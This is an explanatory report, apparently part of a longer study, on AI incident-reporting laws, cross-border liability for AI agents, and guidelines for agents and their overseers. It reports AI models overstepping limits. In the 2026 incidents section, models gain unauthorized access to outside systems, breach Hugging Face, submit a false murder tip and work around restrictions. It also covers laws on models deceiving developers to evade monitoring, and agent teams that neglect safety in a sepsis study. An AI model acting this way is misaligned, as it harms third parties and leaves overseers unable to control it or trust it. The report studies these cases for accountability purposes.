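The EU's AI Act has two sets of reporting rules, but only one is in operation. The other covers high-risk systems, such as AI that screens job applicants or helps to run a water supply. Under those rules, a developer will normally have to report an incident within 15 days of learning of it, or within ten days if someone has died and two if the incident seriously disrupts critical infrastructure. The developer will also have to investigate, and it won't be allowed to change the system in a way that might hide the cause until it has told the authorities.

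These duties were due to start in August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for most systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI covered by existing EU product-safety law. Pinsent Masons lists incident reporting among the postponed duties. When the European Commission proposed the amendments, it was still preparing guidance on reporting serious incidents.

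The Omnibus also narrowed the definition of a "safety component", one of the ways a system can count as high-risk. AI that only improves efficiency no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger people's health and safety. The property firm's agent was supposed to save power, so its developer could argue that the rules don't cover it. A regulator could reply that an agent able to switch off flood pumps is dangerous when it fails.

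The rules for the largest general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine companies for breaking them since August 2026. The Act does not define "undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, allows two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. It also commits companies to analyse the root cause, including any safeguards that failed.

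Since August 2026, EU law has also barred employers from retaliating against employees, contractors or job applicants who report breaches of the AI Act.

### California and New York

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to "frontier" models, which are those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Their developers must report a "critical safety incident", which means any of the following:

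- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorized access to the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works), and a person dies or is injured as a result.
- The developer loses control of the model, and this causes death or injury.
- The model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. This doesn't count if it happens in a test designed to provoke such deception.
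- A catastrophic risk comes true.

A catastrophe here means a single incident in which a model materially contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have helped someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a model's cyberattack caused $900 million in damage but injured nobody, the developer would have to report it only if the model had also deceived the developer in the way described above.

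The report itself gives the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the developer was using the model internally. The developer doesn't have to explain the cause, though it can add information later. The public can't obtain the report under California's public records law. From 2027, the state will publish an anonymized summary each year.

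All frontier developers have to report, but only those with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined for not reporting, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation. For a company with $10 billion in annual revenue, that is 0.01% of revenue, while the EU's maximum of 3% would be $300 million.

California's law protects employees who report dangers more strongly than one might expect from the size of its fines. An employee whose job involves dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents can report a danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. If the company punishes the employee, and the employee shows that the report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel and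 give the person who made a report monthly updates on it. But the protection covers only reports of catastrophic dangers or breaches of the law itself, and it doesn't cover someone who goes to a journalist.

New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Wiley, the 72-hour reporting period begins when the developer concludes that an incident has occurred or has enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. A company therefore can't gain time by delaying a formal conclusion. Fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

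New York's reports will contain the same four items as California's, and the public will be able to file them too, as Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* points out. The new office can also make rules requiring more information after an incident, so it could ask about causes without a new law.

New York's RAISE Act may give employees who flag risks less protection than California's law does. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* lists a ban on firing such employees among the original bill's main requirements, but Wiley's summary of the final law doesn't mention one. Employees can still rely on New York's general whistleblower law.

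### China

China's reporting rules, in force since 1 November 2025, cover all cybersecurity incidents and make no special provision for AI. The duty to report falls mainly on whoever runs the affected network. If an AI agent broke into an online platform in China, the platform would have to report the break-in, while in California any duty to report would fall on the agent's developer. The platform may notice the break-in before the developer does, but it can't explain why the agent attempted it.

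The thresholds are much lower than California's. According to JETRO's *「サイバーセキュリティ法（2025年改正）」および「国家サイバーセキュリティインシデント報告管理弁法」の要点整理と対応策* (2026), a guide for Japanese companies from Japan's trade promotion agency, an operator must report any of these:

- a leak of at least a million people's personal information
- a direct loss of at least 5 million yuan (about $700,000)
- a stoppage of critical infrastructure lasting 30 minutes, or two hours if only its main functions stop
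- harmful content that attackers place on a website and that gets at least 10,000 views

Four hours is not long enough to find out why something happened, so operators can send the basic facts first. They must add the rest within 72 hours according to JETRO, or 24 hours according to CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. Within 30 days of resolving the incident, they must send a full analysis of its causes, harm, corrective action and lessons, as well as the "allocation of liability", which has no equivalent in the other rules here.

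The reporting rules create no penalties of their own (DLA Piper, 2025), but other laws do. If a company neglects its cybersecurity duties and this causes serious harm, such as a huge data leak, the authorities can fine it up to 10 million yuan and each responsible individual up to 1 million yuan. Late, false or concealed reports that lead to serious harm can bring heavier penalties for both the company and the individuals.

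China also rewards prompt reporting. A company that took reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported on time may face a reduced penalty or none, and so may the individuals involved. CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* interprets this as a way to encourage companies to report incidents. The rules encourage anyone to report a major incident but do not protect employees who do so from retaliation.

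| | What the public learns | Maximum fine for a company | Can an individual be fined? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, largest general-purpose models | Nothing automatically | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | No |
| California | An anonymized yearly summary | $1 million per violation | No |
| New York | An anonymized yearly summary from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | No |
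| China | Nothing automatically | 10 million yuan if serious harm results | Yes, up to 1 million yuan |

China is the only jurisdiction in the table that can fine an individual, which seems at odds with the idea from earlier research that Chinese observers focus on the group when assigning blame. But Chinese law can punish the company and the individual together.

### South Korea, Japan and the United Kingdom

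South Korea's AI Basic Act comes closest to requiring incident reports. Developers of the largest models must monitor and respond to AI safety incidents and tell the science ministry how they manage risk. The Act sets no deadline for reporting individual incidents, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A separate law gives companies 24 hours to report hacking.

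Japan's AI law of 2025 has no penalties and no duty to report. The government can investigate harmful uses of AI and expects companies to cooperate. Other laws still apply, so a company that leaks sensitive personal data must tell the privacy regulator within about five days. Since 1 December 2026, it has been a crime for a Japanese employer to fire someone for reporting certain offences. This would not help an employee who reports that an AI system is unsafe if the system breaks no listed law.

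The United Kingdom has no general AI law and relies on rules for particular fields. For example, companies must report a personal data breach within 72 hours, and makers of medical devices must report serious incidents to the medicines regulator. British employment law protects workers who disclose a danger to health and safety, whether or not AI is involved.

### A common format

Regulators can't combine their reports if each describes incidents differently. In February 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework with 29 criteria, only seven of which are mandatory for those who use it. The criteria include what happened, what harm it did and to whom, the industry involved, and the AI system's task. California's four items would fill in only a small part of the framework.

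The framework is voluntary. It sets no deadline, doesn't specify which authority should receive a report, and doesn't protect the person who files one. It includes questions about the AI system and its data, but no dedicated place for the management decisions behind an incident. In the flood case, someone could complete the form without mentioning that the firm had made a single click the only check.

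### What companies disclosed in 2026

In 2026, several AI systems acted on real websites and networks when their developers either believed the systems were only being tested or had not expected them to go so far.

| Incident | When it happened | When the company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| An early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gained access to an outside system | January | 9 September |
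| OpenAI's agents breached the online platform Hugging Face | Between May and July | By 30 July |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July | To police on 7 October, to the public on 9 October |

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had gained unauthorized access to outside systems during security tests. It found them by searching about 141,000 records of its models' activity. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), the company said a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

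The first search had missed a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff came across the missing records in August while preparing material for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models. The company then searched about 481 million records. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. This search found the same four incidents and no others of similar or greater severity. It was far more thorough than the first, but it relied on Anthropic's own model to judge the behaviour of the company's models.

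In September, OpenAI disclosed six reports of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by AI models. A month later, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described further cases involving Claude, such as submitting forms it should not have or working around a restriction to reach data. Some cases involved federal, state or local government websites. Anthropic did not name the organizations, partly at their request, and said it had notified each agency and briefed the White House.

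The Philadelphia police then said publicly that one of the forms had reached their website for tips on unsolved murders. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had asked Claude to invent and carry out sample tasks on randomly chosen webpages. The model filled in the form as though it might know something about a killing. The website marked the tip as spam, so investigators never received it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that US authorities criticized the company for taking two months to tell them, though the delay was 81 days by Fortune's dates.

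The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before and after release, also reported an incident from its own testing of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. Public bodies can therefore have incidents of their own to disclose, just like the companies they check.

### Would the laws have required these reports?

No rule described here clearly required anyone to report the Philadelphia tip, which injured nobody, damaged no property and disrupted no network. The police may still reasonably have wanted to know about it at once, because a false tip that got past the spam filter could have sent detectives after an innocent person. Aviation reporting systems are meant to collect near misses like this, but the AI laws mostly leave them out.

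The Hugging Face breach is a harder case. In California, it would be reportable only if OpenAI's agents had deceived the company itself in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The company makes that judgment first, and it has a reason to decide that the risk was not materially higher. Outsiders can't check the judgment because the reports are confidential, and they can't tell whether OpenAI or Anthropic has filed one.

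In the EU, what must be disclosed, and to whom, depends on whether the AI Act covers the test. The Act exempts research and testing before a model reaches the market, but not testing "in real world conditions". A test that the company meant to keep inside a simulation but that reached real systems doesn't fit either description well.

The deadlines would also have done little to shorten the longest delay. Anthropic took about seven months to find the January incident, and the deadlines in these laws begin only when a company learns of an incident or has good reason to believe one has occurred. California requires large developers to publish how they identify critical safety incidents and to follow what they publish. But developers write those procedures themselves, so a company could comply with the law while searching very little.

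### Whom people blamed

Philadelphia's police directed their complaint at companies, saying that "technology companies must take all appropriate steps necessary" to stop their systems from sending false information. They called the behaviour "unacceptable", according to TechRadar's *Anthropic's AI submitted a false tip-off about an unsolved murder*. Headlines, by contrast, usually made the AI the subject of the sentence, as in "Claude AI submits a false tip". Anthropic also focused its explanation on the model. The company called most of the behaviour "persistence", in which Claude works around an obstacle instead of stopping, and said it would change Claude's training. But it also treated the problem as one of supervision, suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

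The largest public disagreement concerned Hugging Face. On 21 September, a panel of 40 experts set up by the United Nations published a brief on the breach. Global Issues' *UN panel calls for stronger safeguards as AI agents advance* (2026) dates the breach to between May and July, and the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) summarizes the findings. The panel thought the incident combined a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it. It was less concerned that someone had overlooked basic security than that training can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do.

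Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, objected that this turned a company's failure into a technical puzzle and sidelined corporate liability. They have a point, because a reader who learns mainly about the agents' goals may not ask who connected them to the internet or who was watching them. Blaming the model could also lead to the kind of blame leakage that Nguyen and colleagues found among mock jurors. But the panel did list overlooked security as the immediate lesson. It was also mainly explaining what caused the breach, while its critics were asking who should answer for it, so someone can accept the panel's explanation and still blame OpenAI.

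The panel's independence is also in dispute. *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the UN acknowledged conflicts of interest after Byline Times investigated the panel's ties to people who had funded OpenAI and Anthropic. A funder might prefer an explanation based on the model rather than the company, but a conflict of interest doesn't show that the finding is wrong.

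None of this is good evidence of national attitudes. Fortune's article came from the Associated Press, and The Straits Times, a Singaporean newspaper, ran a story filed from San Francisco, so the coverage is little guide to whom people in Singapore would blame. The agency that received the Philadelphia tip criticized it most sharply, and a police force in another country might well have reacted the same way.

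### Investigations in Europe and a channel to Beijing

The EU has gone further than the United States in treating the incidents as a matter for regulators. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models (The Next Web, *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports*, 2026). On 4 December, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers expect the companies to rely on the exemption for research. If the Commission accepts that argument, a developer could have fewer duties when its model escapes from a test than when a customer misuses it.

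The US and Chinese governments have agreed to exchange information. Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that after a summit in September, the US announced regular talks on AI and a channel for AI incidents. When the two presidents met again in November, Donald Trump said they agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details.

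Such a channel could help if an agent built in one country were disrupting systems in the other, because each government could ask what was happening before assuming an attack. But the governments can share only what they know. Under California's law, a company reports to a state emergency office, which may pass the report to the federal government but doesn't have to. The US government would therefore never learn of many incidents and couldn't tell China about them.

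### Learning or blame?

Qinghua Lu, a member of the UN panel, said that aviation, medicine and cybersecurity had learned to manage high-risk systems partly through incident reporting. The AI laws follow those fields more closely on deadlines than on the other features that help people learn.

California's law mostly avoids blame, since nobody has to name a culprit and the public doesn't see the report. But there is little to learn from the reports, because companies don't have to explain the cause. The law doesn't stop the Attorney General from using a report against the company that filed it, so a cautious lawyer would probably advise keeping the plain statement short. New York's law has the same weakness unless its new office uses its power to request more information.

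China's rules require a fuller account of both the lessons and the blame. The final analysis must cover causes, lessons and liability, and the people who write it may work with those who could be fined. An engineer who admits skipping a check gives the authorities someone to blame. The promise of leniency reduces this risk but does not remove it, because the authorities decide afterwards whether the precautions were reasonable. It is still a more explicit reward for coming forward than companies get in California.

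The EU's code of practice is, at least on paper, the best designed for learning from incidents, because it requires a root-cause analysis and the fines fall on the company. But signing it is voluntary, and the rules for high-risk systems, which would cover many more ordinary accidents, don't start until December 2027.

A just culture policy protects a pilot who reports their own honest mistake to an outside body, but none of these laws offers similar protection. Whistleblower laws mostly help people who report a danger or somebody else's breach. In the flood case, the employee who clicked "approve" without reading would have nowhere to report this safely. There is good reason not to extend the same protection to companies, because a developer that could escape liability by filing a report would have less incentive to prevent accidents.

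Nobody knows whether any of this changes how often people report. California's first yearly summary is due from January 2027 and New York's from January 2028. Neither will show what share of incidents companies report, because the total number of incidents is unknown. Public databases of AI incidents don't supply that total, since they depend heavily on what journalists happen to find. There are no figures comparing AI reporting before and after a change in the law, like those for Danish air traffic controllers, and none comparing countries.

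Anthropic's searches are rare evidence of how much a company can miss. The first found three of the four incidents now known, and the fourth came to light only because staff were preparing records for outsiders. Four cases at one company are too few to estimate how often companies miss incidents. Government inspectors could measure under-reporting in American hospitals only because they had patient records to check the incident reports against. Anyone producing a comparable figure for AI companies would need similar access to their logs.

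## Who answers for an AI agent that acts across borders?

Suppose the flood now involves three countries. An American company built the model, a South Korean company built the agent on top of it, and a German property firm uses the agent in Munich, where the tenant's home floods. The tenant's easiest claim is still a domestic one, against the property firm. The foreign companies matter if the firm is bankrupt or wasn't careless, or if it pays the tenant and wants to recover some of the money from them.

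### A flooded home in Germany

A German court can hear claims against all three companies. EU rules mostly let each country decide when its courts can hear a case against a company from outside the EU, and German law lets victims sue where the harm happened.

The court then has to decide whose law applies. For product claims between parties from different countries, an EU regulation known as Rome II gives an order, and the court normally uses the first of these that fits:

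1. the law of the country where the victim lives, if the product was on the market there
2. the law of the country where the buyer acquired the product, if it was on the market there
3. the law of the country where the damage occurred, if the product was on the market there

If the maker could not reasonably have foreseen sales of such a product in that country, the law of the maker's own country applies instead. Courts in France, Spain, the Netherlands and a few other EU countries use an older treaty.

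The Korean company sells its agent in Germany, so German law applies, including the new strict liability rules for software. German law would still apply if the court decided that a cloud service isn't a product for this purpose, because the general rule is to apply the law of the country where the damage occurred. But if the company had never offered the agent in Germany, and the property firm had got it through a sister company in Seoul, the court would move to the second step and apply Korean law, which probably doesn't impose strict liability for stand-alone software.

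The location of the servers, or of the employee who clicked "approve", normally doesn't affect which country's law applies. One faulty update that floods homes in ten countries could therefore lead to claims under ten different laws.

The tenant's right to sue a foreign maker's importer or authorized representative is more useful for physical goods than for cloud software. If the property firm subscribed on the Korean company's website, there may be no importer, because the firm bought the agent for its own use. Without an importer or representative, a company that stores and ships the goods can be liable, but a cloud service isn't stored in a warehouse or shipped. A European reseller would help the tenant, because it would either count as the importer or have a month to name a responsible company in the EU.

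The American company is more likely to have a representative in Europe. The EU's AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint one, and the product liability rules define a representative broadly enough that the same person might be liable for the flood, though no court has decided this. The AI Act has a similar requirement for high-risk systems, but it hasn't taken effect and may never cover the agent.

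### Collecting the money

If the Korean company ignores the judgment, the tenant would first try to collect from its assets in the EU. For example, a German court could order the company's other German customers to pay their subscription fees to the tenant. If that fails, a Korean court has to agree to enforce the judgment. It would check that the German court had good grounds to hear the case, that the company received the papers in time to defend itself, that the result doesn't offend Korean public policy, and that German courts would enforce a similar Korean judgment. An ordinary award for ruined belongings should meet these conditions.

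The United States has no treaty with Germany on enforcing judgments, but most American states have similar tests in their own law. American punitive damages are hard to enforce abroad. Germany's highest civil court refused to enforce the punitive part of a Californian award in 1992, and Japan's Supreme Court did the same with another Californian award in 1997.

The 2019 Hague Judgments Convention was meant to make enforcement more predictable, but by the end of 2025 the United States, Japan and South Korea had not joined it. Even if they joined, the convention might not help this tenant much. It generally covers a judgment for property damage only if the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country where the court sits, or if the defendant has some other link to that country, such as a branch. In this case, the employee clicked in Munich and the developer designed the agent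 in Seoul.

Companies can avoid most of this by agreeing to arbitration, because more than 170 countries have joined a treaty on enforcing arbitration awards. But their contract may allow one company to recover only a little from the other. Suppose the property firm pays the tenant $90,000 and wants $30,000 back for the developer's share of the fault. If the contract validly caps claims at one year's subscription fees, and those are $6,000, the firm bears $84,000 of the loss. The cap doesn't bind the tenant, who never signed the contract.

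### The same home in Japan

Now move the building to Osaka and give it a Japanese owner, keeping the same agent and model.

| Claim against the South Korean company | Home in Munich | Home in Osaka |
|---|---|---|
| Can a local court hear it? | Yes | Yes, if the company could have foreseen harm in Japan |
| Whose law applies? | German | Japanese |
| What must the tenant prove? | A defect that caused the damage, with help from presumptions | Negligence that caused the damage |
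| Does anyone local stand in for the company? | Its importer or representative, if it has one | Generally not |

Japan's choice-of-law act has a special rule for products, which applies the law of the place where the victim received the product. The tenant never received the agent, so the general rule for wrongful harm probably applies instead. Under that rule, the law of the place where the harm occurred applies, unless nobody would ordinarily have foreseen harm there. Foreign companies that do continuing business in Japan have to appoint a representative in the country. The tenant can serve court papers on the representative, but the representative doesn't owe the company's debts.

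The Osaka tenant may find it hard to prove negligence without seeing how the companies tested their software. A US federal statute lets people involved in a foreign lawsuit ask a US court to order a company in its district to hand over evidence. The tenant might get the American company's test records this way without suing that company, though the court can refuse.

Nobody's nationality affects any of this. A Japanese tenant in Munich has the same claim as a German neighbour.

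### When an agent's words bind a company

An agent can also cause trouble by making a promise. After a death in the family in 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot replied that customers could claim the discount after booking. As GZERO Media reports, the airline's actual policy required them to apply before the flight.

In 2024, British Columbia's small-claims tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$812, including interest and fees, because the airline had carelessly given the customer wrong information through its chatbot and the customer had reasonably relied on it. The tribunal didn't find that the chatbot had made a contract. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't responsible for what its chatbot told people, but the tribunal replied that it made "no difference whether the information comes from a static page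 or a chatbot". The tribunal's decisions don't bind other courts, though GZERO Media thought this one could set a precedent.

A Chinese court reached the opposite result in December 2025. According to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), a user named Liang asked a general-purpose chatbot about university admissions and got false information about a campus. When Liang tried to correct it, the chatbot insisted it was right, offered to pay 100,000 yuan if it was wrong, and suggested suing in the Hangzhou Internet Court. Liang sued there for 9,999 yuan.

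The court rejected the claim. It held that an AI system can't make a promise of its own because it isn't a legal person. It also found no evidence that the company had used the chatbot to offer compensation, and thought Liang could not reasonably have taken the chatbot's offer as the company's commitment. Sixth Tone's *AI Developer Not Liable for Hallucination Errors* explains that users have to show fault and harm in such cases. The court found neither, since the company had warned users about mistakes and taken the usual technical precautions. Chambers lists the case among those that matter for future decisions by Chinese courts.

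The facts of these cases differ too much for them to show a contrast between Canadian and Chinese views of responsibility. Air Canada's chatbot was answering questions about the airline's own fares on its own website, and Moffatt paid more for a ticket as a result. Liang's chatbot was answering a question about a university that its operator didn't run, and then offered money unprompted. The Hangzhou court might well have decided differently if an airline had set up a chatbot to explain its refunds.

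The United Nations has proposed a common rule for contracts. UNCITRAL (2025), its commission on international trade law, published a Model Law on Automated Contracting that countries can adopt or adapt. A court would apply it roughly as follows:

1. If the parties agreed on how to decide whose action it was, the court follows their agreement.
2. If they didn't, the action belongs to the person who used the system for that purpose. The court considers who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited.
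3. That person can't disown the action just because the result was unexpected.
4. Under an optional article, the other side can't rely on the action if the person could not reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or should have known, that the person did not expect it.

Suppose the property firm's agent orders 400 pumps instead of four. The order counts as the firm's. If the supplier has serviced the building for years and knows it has four pumps, the supplier probably can't hold the firm to the order. A new supplier that sells to large construction companies might be able to.

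The Model Law would probably not have changed the result of either chatbot case. Moffatt had no reason to doubt what the airline's chatbot said about fares, but a user who is offered 100,000 yuan during an argument should suspect that nobody at the company intended it.

UNCITRAL's Model Law covers attribution, which identifies the person behind an automated system's action, but leaves liability, including who pays for a flood, to other law. UNCITRAL avoided calling a system's output a "decision" because the word might imply that the system has a will of its own. The optional article leaves much room for argument about what people should have known, so companies may prefer to settle the matter by contract. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) contains draft standard terms for this, which the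 European Law Institute had not yet approved in May.

### What guidelines expect of agents and overseers

Court rulings come after the harm. Governments and AI companies have also written down how agents and the people around them should behave beforehand.

| | Whom it guides | Main expectation | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's framework for agentic AI | Organizations that deploy agents | Named people stay accountable, and humans approve risky steps | Guidance |
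| Microsoft's draft code | Microsoft's own models | Human control comes before finishing the task | Draft, not yet used in training |
| OpenAI's Model Spec | OpenAI's models | The model serves what people want, within firm limits | In use |

Singapore launched a governance framework for AI agents in January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) calls it the first comprehensive guide of its kind for businesses. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), divides responsibility inside an organization among senior decision-makers, product teams, cybersecurity staff and users. For example, leaders decide what agents may be used for, and product teams test and monitor them. IMDA also recommends that contracts with outside suppliers state each side's obligations.

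IMDA recommends human approval for actions that are high-stakes, irreversible or out of the ordinary. Switching off a flood pump is at least high-stakes, so the property firm was right to require approval, but it made a mistake in how it asked. IMDA recommends short requests that make the risk clear. It cites a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent that explains complicated commands and their side effects in plain language before the user approves them. The property firm could have told its employee, "This stops the pump that keeps water out of the ground-floor flats."

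IMDA says organizations should also check whether approval still works by tracking how often people reject the agent's proposals and how long they take to respond. Response times are useful, but the rejection rate is hard to interpret. If one proposal in 200 is bad, a perfect overseer rejects 0.5% of all proposals, while one who approves everything without reading it rejects 0%. Over a week of 400 proposals, the two would differ by only two rejections. A better test would be to plant harmless fake proposals that anyone paying attention should reject, and count how many are approved.

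Microsoft and OpenAI direct their guidance at the models. In September 2026, Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*. Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026) reports that the draft bars the company's models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning. A model should also fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). Reuters' *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026) links the draft to growing industry concern about controlling future AI.

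In October, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* (2026), the company made faithfulness to human intent the foundation of the spec. Under the revision, models should normally treat instructions as the clearest sign of what people want, but use judgment where the instructions don't cover a situation. For example, an agent told to save power should infer that its user doesn't want it to cause a flood.

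In the flood case, OpenAI's rules would be most useful when the agent is deciding whether switching off the pump is a sensible way to save power, and Microsoft's would be most useful later, if the agent runs into a lock on the pump and looks for a way around it. Neither document settles who pays. But a tenant's lawyer could quote a published standard as evidence of what customers were entitled to expect from the model, which gives companies a reason to promise only what their models can do.

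### Responsibility inside a team of agents

Many companies now use several agents together, so one agent can leave a problem for another, just as people do. Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested this with Anthropic's Claude models in *Aligning AI Teams*. In one task, a single agent or a team of nine had to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The team had a project manager and eight coders, each responsible for one part.

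The agents were supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases while spending no more than $1,000 per patient on average. They could not do both, so they had to choose between safety and money. Treatment cost $4,000 and sending a patient home cost $500. With 28 sepsis cases among 100 test patients, catching the required 27 would cost at least $1,445 per patient, even if the program treated nobody else.

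Teams of agents usually made less safe choices than single agents did. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, the team's program had a sepsis detection rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and five points or less for the remaining two. Agents in teams were less likely to test the whole program, and when they noticed that it missed patients, they were more likely to treat this as somebody else's problem. Psychologists call this diffusion of responsibility when people do it.

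Srinivasan and colleagues then tried various remedies. The table shows how much higher the share of sepsis cases caught was with each remedy than with an ordinary team, in percentage points. The second column shows the gain that remains after subtracting the part statistically linked to whether agents tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it.

| | Gain over an ordinary team | Gain after accounting for testing, noticing and fixing |
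|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24 | 4 |
| Team with a group chat | 13 | 3 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26 | 6 |
| Team with a safety document | 15 | 14 |
| Team with both a lead and a document | 32 | 12 |

One of the eight coders was the safety lead, responsible for the safety of the whole program and allowed to change anyone's work. Naming a lead made agents more likely to check for problems and fix them. The manager's document, which set out safety requirements at the start, seems to have worked by making each coder more cautious. Only the combination of the two worked reliably across the models.

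Telling every coder that they were personally responsible for safety did not close the gap, nor did having the coders review each other's work. This is a problem for companies whose policy is that safety is everyone's job.

These results have limitations. For the second column, another Claude model read the transcripts and labelled the agents' behaviour. It had each program's results before it started, so it may have searched harder for neglect in the bad runs, although it had to quote evidence. The link between these behaviours and safety was also weaker in a second task, building a news recommender. Mythos Preview's gap there was three points, the smallest of the five models. All the models came from one company, and two of the researchers work there.

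The study also can't show that naming a safety lead works in human teams, whose members have careers to protect and may resent a colleague with power over their work. A safety lead that is an AI agent can't answer to anyone outside the team. The property firm could put such an agent in charge of its pumps, but the tenant would still have to sue the firm.

### When a machine explains its own failure

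When something goes wrong, an AI agent may be the first to explain it to the people affected. In an experiment by Victoria Groom and colleagues (2010), participants taught a robot their preferences, and it performed badly. The robot then blamed the participant, itself or the two of them as a team. Participants reacted strongly against the robot that blamed them and preferred the one that blamed itself.

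Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert (2023) had people work with a robot that made three mistakes, and compared how well its apologies, denials, explanations and promises to do better repaired trust. None fully restored trust after repeated mistakes. Neither study compared countries, and the participants had lost nothing of value.

If the agent tells the tenant "I'm sorry, I made a mistake," the apology may please the tenant but draw attention away from whoever allowed the agent to control the pump. The tenant could also quote it in court as the firm's own statement, as Moffatt did with the chatbot's message. It seems safer for the property firm to let the agent report what happened and leave apologies and offers of money to a person with the authority to make them.

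### Choices for a company in several countries

A company that uses the same agent in Munich, Osaka and Chicago can't know in advance who will investigate an accident or whom they will suspect, so it should keep records that could support either an individual or an organizational explanation. For the flood, records about the individual would show who approved the proposal, what was on the screen and how long the person took. Records about the organization would show who decided that one click was enough, how many proposals each employee handled, what near misses staff had reported and which version of the agent was running.

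Good evidence from past accidents supports keeping both kinds of record. Post Office prosecutors could blame subpostmasters partly because the accused could not see what Horizon had done. The claim that these records would be enough for an AI agent is an inference. Employers can also use such records to spy on staff, so in Germany, for instance, an employer with a works council normally needs its agreement before introducing software that monitors employees' behaviour.

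The company should also name a senior person responsible for what the agent is allowed to do. Karimova and LeMay (2026) argue in *When no one is responsible* that organizations lose track of accountability when they spread decisions over committees, procedures, technology and outside partners. They recommend tracing how decisions flow to find where accountability disappears, but their article brings together earlier research and doesn't test this recommendation. The experiment with Claude teams supports naming one person, but only by analogy.

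A named person can easily become a scapegoat, particularly where people expect leaders to answer for things they did not do. To prevent this, the company should give that person the power to change or stop the agent, and record when they took the job. With these safeguards, the new principal in the tainted-lunch study would have had a good defence.

Overseers also need real power, and there is more evidence for this. The Uber crash showed the danger of relying on a single overseer, and an overseer who can't affect the outcome may still take the blame for it, becoming what Elish called a moral crumple zone. That power includes enough time to check proposals. If an employee gets 400 proposals a week and a proper check takes three minutes, checking them takes 20 hours. If the agent handles the 380 routine ones alone, the employee can spend 15 minutes on each of the other 20 and finish in five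 hours. The employee should also be able to reject a proposal without having to explain a missed savings target. Any estimate of how much these measures would reduce accidents with AI agents is still a guess.

Some local variation makes sense only in apologies, because people and courts in different places may treat the same apology differently. A company could write one factual account of the flood, including the time of the click and what was missing from the screen, and translate it for everyone. Local staff could then write the accompanying apology.

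The facts have to stay the same whatever the local culture, because people will compare the versions. If the company tells tenants in Osaka that it takes full responsibility and tells tenants in Chicago that an employee made an error, a lawyer in Chicago will find the Osaka letter. The advice to vary the wording is partly inference, since the evidence on how people hear apologies comes mostly from students.

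### The case against tailoring by nationality

It would be a bad idea to use the research on culture and blame to decide who should be held responsible in each country, for instance by disciplining individual employees in the United States and having a director resign in Japan. Even if every average in that research were correct, averages are weak evidence about the particular tenant, employee or judge involved.

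The averages are also too unreliable to base a policy on. Someone who designed a policy around individualism, for example, would not have anticipated the gap between British and American participants in the experiment on AI-written blog posts.

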